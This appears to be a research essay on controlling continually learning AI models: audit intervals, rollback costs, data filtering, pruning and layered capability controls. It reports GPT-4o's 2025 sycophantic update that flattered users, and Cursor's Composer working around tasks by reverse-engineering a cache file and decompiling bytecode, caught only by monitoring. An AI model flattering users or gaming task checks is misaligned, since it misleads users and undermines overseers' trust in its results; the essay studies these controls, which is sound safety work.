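Suppose the developer runs a full audit every seven days, and someone notices a fault ten days after it entered the model. At least one audit has passed the faulty version in the meantime, so the developer has to go back to the last audit before the fault. That audit could have taken place up to seven days before the fault began. The rollback then discards as many as 17 days of learning, or about 80 five-hour checkpoints. In general,

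most learning lost = time between audits + time taken to notice the fault

| Time between audits | Time to notice the fault | Most learning lost | Five-hour checkpoints lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 10 days | 17 days | 82 |
| 1 day | 10 days | 11 days | 53 |
| 7 days | 2 days | 9 days | 43 |
| 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 14 |

Daily audits would save up to six days of learning. Noticing the fault after two days instead of ten would save eight days and reduce the time users spend with the faulty version. A developer who had kept every checkpoint could avoid much of the loss caused by the audit interval by running the full audit on versions from just before the fault and restoring the latest one that passed. The developer would still lose the ten days of learning after the fault began.

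The calculation leaves out the time needed to put the old version back into service, which can be short even for a very large product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, flattering users and reinforcing their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

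The update had passed OpenAI's review. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The company believes that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

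This rollback reversed a change in behaviour after a single planned update, so it is not evidence that audits can catch knowledge that builds up over hundreds of cycles. The fault was also unusually easy to notice, because it affected the tone of ordinary conversations and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Unwanted virology knowledge in a coding assistant would be harder to notice, because programmers rarely ask about virology and someone who got a good answer would have little reason to complain. Without off-domain tests, a developer might take months to find it, and the ten days in the example would be optimistic.

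### Slow drift

Suppose the developer rejects any version that scores more than 3 points above the previous week's version on an off-domain exam. If the true score rises by half a point a week, the model should pass every time, yet after a year it will have gained 26 points. Comparing each version with the original under the same limit would catch the rise in about seven weeks. A tighter weekly limit wouldn't work nearly as well, because on a test the size of O'Brien and colleagues' 868-question set, chance alone shifts a score near 25% by about 1.5 points, three times the weekly rise.

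Even when the developer finds the drift, a short rollback removes little of it. In the earlier worked example, the filter lets through 5 million off-domain tokens a day, so going back 17 days would undo what the model learned from 85 million of them. After a year of learning, the model would have trained on about 1.8 billion, and the restored copy would still have trained on more than 95% of those. Removing the rest would mean going back to the original model and losing a year of permitted learning.

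The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which trigger an automatic re-evaluation when a system moves too far from its evaluated state. When the goal is to keep a system's knowledge narrow, drift should be measured by the change in elicitation test scores rather than in the weights, because even a tiny weight change can draw out a lot of ability.

### Knowledge that nobody tested for

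Like a forget set, an audit covers only the subjects the developer has listed. Adding subjects helps but also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly fails a sound checkpoint 1% of the time, about 18% of sound checkpoints will fail at least one.

In-domain training can also strengthen skills that no one thought to exclude. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild features deleted from a program. In one, the model reverse-engineered a leftover cache file to find a missing function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the form in which a Java program runs, to reconstruct part of a third-party library. Attackers use reverse engineering to find weaknesses in software, so a company might want a narrow coding assistant to be bad at it. Cursor found both workarounds with monitoring tools. A test that scored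 only the finished program would have counted them as successes.

If developers discover that their tests missed some knowledge, they can test saved checkpoints to find out when the model gained it. But there may be no narrow version to restore. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same general model as Composer 2, so going back to that model would bring back whatever it knows about virology. A rollback can also undo earlier unlearning. If developers removed a subject from the model last week and restore a checkpoint from the week before, they have to remove it again.

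### Memory stores left unrestored

Restoring the parameters does not change notes that the system saved as text. If the withdrawn version wrote a summary of an exploit to a shared store, the restored version can look it up. OpenAI reports that users' saved memories sometimes worsened sycophancy, although it has no evidence that they did so broadly. A complete rollback would need a copy of the store from the same date as the checkpoint. Users would then lose legitimate notes about their projects written since that date, so a developer might prefer to set all the newer notes aside and filter them before putting them back.

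The developer can't remove all of the withdrawn version's output. Users will have added its code to their own projects, where the restored model will read it in later sessions. Training on any conversations with the withdrawn version that are still in the training queue could also bring back some of its traits through subliminal learning, but the developer can delete the queue.

### The same stream teaches the same thing

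If the developer restores a checkpoint and resumes training without changing anything else, the model will probably relearn the same knowledge at about the same rate. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that OpenAI had relied too much on short-term feedback, so besides rolling back the model, it was revising how it collected feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. For off-domain knowledge, the equivalent is to improve the filter before training resumes.

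To do that, the developer needs to know what got through. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends detailed logs of what a system learns from use. With such logs and a full set of checkpoints, a developer could trace a sudden rise in virology scores to one five-hour batch, search it for the documents responsible and add them to the filter's training examples. The search would take some work, because the batch might contain billions of tokens. Slow drift would be harder to trace, because every batch contributes a little.

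The developer could then filter the data from the discarded weeks again and retrain the restored model on what remained. This should recover much of the lost learning in a system that learns by imitating text. It is less suitable for Composer, which learns from rewards for its own recent output, because the saved interactions would come from withdrawn versions. Jackson and colleagues say that training on another version's output is harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Such a system would have to relearn much of what it lost from new interactions with users.

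## What the controls cost in ability to adapt

A rollback can discard weeks of useful learning, and the other controls can also slow a system's learning in its own subject. Either effect lowers adaptive performance, which is how well the system improves at its own task as conditions change. Excluding a subject does little harm if the system never needed it for permitted work, but it can do a lot if permitted skills build on that subject.

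### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which networks could learn one difficult skill only if they were also trained on simpler ones. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s. The first few digits, called control bits, determine which of the remaining digits matter. The network must output the parity of those digits, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s.

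Suppose there are two control bits, followed by the digits 1 0 1 1. If the control bits are 1 0, only the first two digits count, and the answer is odd because they contain one 1. If the control bits are 0 1, only the last two digits count, and the answer is even because they contain two 1s. If the control bits are 1 1, all four digits count, and the answer is odd because there are three 1s. A network that can already do the two simple tasks can solve the combined one by putting their answers together, since an odd number plus an even number is odd. If it had never seen the simple tasks, it would have to discover all the relevant digits at once.

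The full version had four control bits and 64 other digits. Each of the four simple tasks depended on four digits, so the combined task depended on 16. There are 635,376 ways to choose four digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple and combined tasks together, and 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples, even though each training step contained 2,000 examples of the combined task in both cases.

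Those networks had two hidden layers. Of 40 networks with one hidden layer, only 19 learned the combined skill from the broader training, and they took much longer. This fits the explanation that the first layer solves the simple tasks and the second combines the answers.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real subject areas show such strong effects. They also give self-driving cars as a counter-example, since these don't need to train on a broad collection of text as language models do. For a coding assistant, the result is mainly a reason to be careful with allow-lists. Programming builds on arithmetic, logic and ordinary English, so an allow-list that admitted only code might exclude the easier material a model needs to learn harder code.

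A continually learning system built on a general model already has most of these simpler skills. The risk is greater for a system whose developer filtered the pretraining data, especially if its permitted domain later expands. For example, a coding assistant that the developer starts selling to hospitals may have trouble learning to write software that checks drug doses, because it never learned basic medicine.

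### Cutting a general model down

A developer could instead train a model broadly and then prune it, which means deleting the neurons or other components that seem to matter least for the chosen task. The developer then trains the smaller model a little more to repair the damage.

Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share neurons, so pruning does not always make a model narrow. They trained parity networks on two separate families of tasks, then pruned them to keep only one. Even when they pruned as heavily as they could without losing the wanted skill for good, a little retraining often restored some of the unwanted one. How much came back depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. When they trained the network on the wanted task before pruning, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero, they could not restore the unwanted skill at any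 level of pruning.

Pruning was still the most efficient of the methods the researchers compared for making small specialised models. In one test, pruned networks reached 97% accuracy at recognising handwritten even digits with fewer training examples than networks of the same size trained from scratch or by distillation. In another, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, and retrained it on Python code. It needed less data to predict Python well than new models of similar size, including those distilled from a larger model.

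When Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model for Python and then retrained it moderately, deleting random components worked about as well as deleting those ranked least important for Python. The ranking had evidently not identified a separate set of Python neurons. The researchers did not test their digit and Python models outside those domains, so the results show that pruning makes a model smaller but leave open whether it narrows the model's knowledge.

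They also question whether a narrow model can match a general one at all. If a general model's intelligence consists of many separate skills, a developer should be able to transfer the useful ones into a narrow model without losing strength. If it comes from one unified algorithm, an equally strong narrow model may be hard to build. In the earlier experiments, training on mathematics improved coding and training on puzzles improved mathematics, which suggests that at least some of a model's ability is general.

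### Where exclusion is cheap

In the experiments so far, excluding a subject has done very little harm to a model's abilities in distant subjects. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities after filtering out dual-use biology, and Maiwald and colleagues' protein models predicted non-viral proteins almost as well without viral data. Abilities in nearby subjects declined more. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology, performance in medicine and chemistry also fell.

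O'Brien and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure the cost of having less training data, because they gave every model the same amount of training. The filtered models were trained on some permitted documents more than once to make up for those removed. In the last stage of training, one filtered model also received replacement documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text similar. A popular coding assistant could replace discarded data just as easily, but a specialised system with a few hundred users might have no other data to use.

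False positives do the most harm in data close to the boundary of what is being filtered. In that last stage, which included more specialised text, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore kept nearly half of the documents that the list alone would have removed.

A developer can also recover some of the lost usefulness without training on the excluded subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could give trusted users access to a database on that subject, since filtered models can still use documents in their context window. The hospital's programmers, but not other customers, could then consult medical references through the assistant. The developer would have to keep those sessions out of the update stream.

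### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing data

Exclusion is harder when the unwanted skill resembles the permitted work. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model with strong coding ability, after removing security-related data to make it worse at hacking. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, so the case is an unusually close commercial parallel to filtering the data for one large update.

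According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that its model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced this to security material in its general mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

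The cuts doubled the failure rate but prevented only a small part of the improvement. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Post-training without the cuts raised this by 57.2 points, and post-training with them raised it by 47.7, about five-sixths as much. Some security data may have slipped through, ordinary coding practice may have taught the skill, or Kimi K3 may already have known a lot about exploits and learned to use that knowledge better. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but a developer who relied on a filter alone would have reason to worry about all three.

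On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and above GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. So it was still a very capable coding model after the cuts. These scores are for the released version only, so they don't show whether it would have coded better without the cuts.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more limited aim than keeping a model's knowledge narrow. A model that solves 81% of these tasks can meet that aim if the best closed models do better, but it would fail any reasonable test of whether a coding assistant is bad at hacking.

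### Models that go stale

A frozen model can't acquire new off-domain knowledge in its parameters, but it also can't keep up with changes in its own subject. The faster the subject changes, the more outdated the model becomes.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) measured it across 29 versions of software libraries, the shared code that programmers build on. Some of the models tested had a knowledge cutoff (the date their training data ends) within the period the benchmark covers. Their scores on functions that change between versions dropped by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it.

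Even three models with training cutoffs after every release in the benchmark still did worse on changing functions, and the gap was widest for the newest releases. *LibEvoBench* attributes this to how little code using a new version exists at the time of training. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine, where accuracy fell roughly linearly as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Learning from use could help, because users' sessions would include some of the first code written for a new version.

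Other measurements of staleness give conflicting results. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline after the cutoff in eight frontier models, using questions that a language model had written from research papers published over 26 months. Rephrasing the questions in existing tests also removed declines seen there. Some apparent staleness may therefore come from models having seen the older questions in training. But *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) did find a decline, also using questions written by language models. It used 31,510 questions to test how well models predicted news events between January 2020 and December 2024. Over that period, performance fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple choice.

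That decline doesn't purely measure staleness either, because models could have read about some of the earlier events in training. Searching recent news articles improved the answers but did not stop the decline, and this result is more relevant to a frozen system. A text store can supply a software library's new documentation, but the model may still use the library less well than if it had practised with the new version.

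### What restricted updates give up

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to compare frozen models with restricted ones. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time, and then tested how well each model predicted text from different periods.

The table gives some of their results as percentages. Each figure is how much higher perplexity was than for models trained on every new month without restrictions, so a positive number means worse predictions. PyTorch and NumPy are software libraries, and Stack Overflow is a site where programmers ask questions.

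| Approach | General web text | Stack Overflow | PyTorch documentation | NumPy documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop updating | +17% | +10% | +19% | about 0 |
| Retrain from scratch every two years | +5% | +1% | +6% | −6% |
| Penalise changes to important parameters | +2% | +3% | +7% | about 0 |
| Use old data for half of each update | +2% | +2% | +3% | −3% |

The first row is an average over all later periods, which for general web text were about three years ahead on average. In the last two rows, each model was tested on text from about the time of its latest training. The second row shows results for the most recently retrained model at each point, so some of the test text dates from up to about two years after that training.

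Stopping updates hurt performance on PyTorch, which changes quickly, but not on NumPy, which is older and more stable. The elastic weight consolidation penalty preserved more knowledge of old web pages but clearly slowed learning about PyTorch. Repeating old data also hurt performance on PyTorch, although it helped on NumPy because much of the useful material was old. A developer who repeats audited data in every cycle to limit how much a system changes would probably see the same pattern.

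Retraining from scratch lets the developer filter all the data again and audit the result. In Li and colleagues' experiments, doing this every two years used 2.6 times as much compute as a continual method that repeated old data and lowered the learning rate over time. The continual method almost matched retraining on general web text. Retraining more often would keep the model more up to date but use even more compute.

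These experiments measured how well models predict web text and did not test adapters. The medical exam results from Gupta and colleagues give a rough idea of what adapters lose. LoRA produced about 85% of the improvement that full fine-tuning did, and sparse memory produced 46%. LoRA's shortfall might be smaller when an update contains little new material, and larger once the adapter has little capacity left.

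Other controls have drawbacks that are easier to overlook in a single cycle. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, Selective Gradient Masking slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%, and each round of unlearning can remove a few per cent of a model's usefulness.

How much learning a system loses to rollback depends mostly on how often the developer rolls it back. Suppose that happens four times a year. If each rollback discards 17 days of learning, the worst case in the earlier example, the system loses 68 days a year, or 19%. If daily audits and quicker detection reduce each loss to three days, it loses 12 days a year, or about 3%.

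How much a 17-day rollback loses depends on what the system learned in those days. If the 17% loss on general web text built up evenly over three years, going back 17 days would raise perplexity by only about 0.25%, and the system would soon catch up by training on current data. Skills learned from rewards are harder to replace, so for a product like Cursor's, even a short rollback might undo a noticeable part of the gain from learning in use.

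### Combining the controls

A developer who combines controls may be able to use milder versions of each. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for this approach to capability control, their term for setting hard limits on what a system can do in any context. They divide the methods into three layers. Data controls, such as filtering, miss some of the unwanted material. Learning controls, such as unlearning, can be undone by later changes to the parameters. System controls check requests, answers and tool use while the product runs. They sometimes offer firm guarantees, but anyone with the weights can bypass them.

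Most controls for keeping a continually learning system narrow belong to the first two layers. A system control could also refuse virology questions before they reach a coding assistant. This could limit harm until the next audit, though it would not narrow the model's knowledge. The developer could also easily keep refused requests out of training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering combined with circuit breaking. Filtering alone protected well against fine-tuning but did worse than circuit breaking when the prompt contained 16 worked examples. Models with both protections resisted that prompting, and attacks on their internal activations, better than models with filtering alone. Their results on other tests were similar. Circuit breaking also made up for filtering's weakness on open-book questions.

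The gain from that combination may not last in a continually learning system, because circuit breaking wore off quickly under harmless fine-tuning. A developer would have to apply it again before every release.

Adding another control doesn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues tried training models on false biology documents, expecting this to make the real subject harder to learn. It gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess. Siddiqui and colleagues cite work suggesting that filtering can make later control harder, because a model that has seen little of a subject forms a poor internal representation of it. Rathi and Radford's results suggest otherwise, since their model learned more easily to refuse medical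 questions after token removal.

The benefit of combining controls also depends on whether they fail on the same items. Suppose a filter and a second control would each miss 2% of off-domain material on its own. If their errors are unrelated, 0.04% gets past both. But if both rely on similar labels, the second might miss half of what the first missed, and 25 times as much, or 1%, would get through. Filtering, gradient routing, unlearning and audits can all depend on the same list of subjects, so a subject missing from that list could get past all of them.

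Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that limits on capability, rather than training a model to follow human intentions and values, cause most of the performance loss that developers attribute to safety work. They argue that spreading the limits over several layers should do less damage than relying on changes to the weights alone. This is a conjecture, and the performance losses from several controls could also add up. They also address the objection that dangerous knowledge is too entangled with useful knowledge to remove cleanly, replying that making the dangerous knowledge harder to bring out is still worthwhile. That is a good reply if the aim is to stop attackers with limited resources, but it is weaker for a continually learning system, because the developer funds the training that may bring the knowledge back.

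### Competition and unbounded updates

Even a modest loss of adaptability could matter if a rival avoids it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly offer systems whose updates are both unreadable and unbounded (free to drift any distance from the tested version). But it expects open-source developers to release such systems once continual learning is widespread. If those systems perform much better, companies that would otherwise prefer bounded updates may feel pressure to follow.

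This argument depends on a large difference in performance. But the essay argues that bounded, readable updates may be enough for most learning on the job, and that systems using them could plausibly automate most white-collar work. A coding assistant, for example, has to learn new library versions, its customers' conventions and the causes of past mistakes. Much of this fits in text notes that a developer can inspect and delete.

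The hardest research problems may be the exceptions. The essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing new fields, and then more fields that build on them, would require continual changes to the weights. In his view, a context window could not hold centuries of unfamiliar, interconnected knowledge in a usable form. Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in this open-ended way. If they can, the essay suggests that companies might keep unbounded systems mostly in-house, share them with trusted partners, and regularly release tested snapshots to everyone else.

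A narrow product seldom needs to invent new fields, so its developer should have less reason to allow unbounded updates. Li and colleagues' results give this some support. Their penalty for moving the weights away from the previous month's values kept about 60% of the benefit of updating on PyTorch documentation and 86% on general web text. However, the penalty restricted each update without limiting total drift, so a system that had to stay close to its original audited version might lose more of the benefit. Customers would also judge a coding assistant by the work it completes rather than by how well it predicts documentation, and no long-running study seems to have compared bounded and unbounded updates on that basis.
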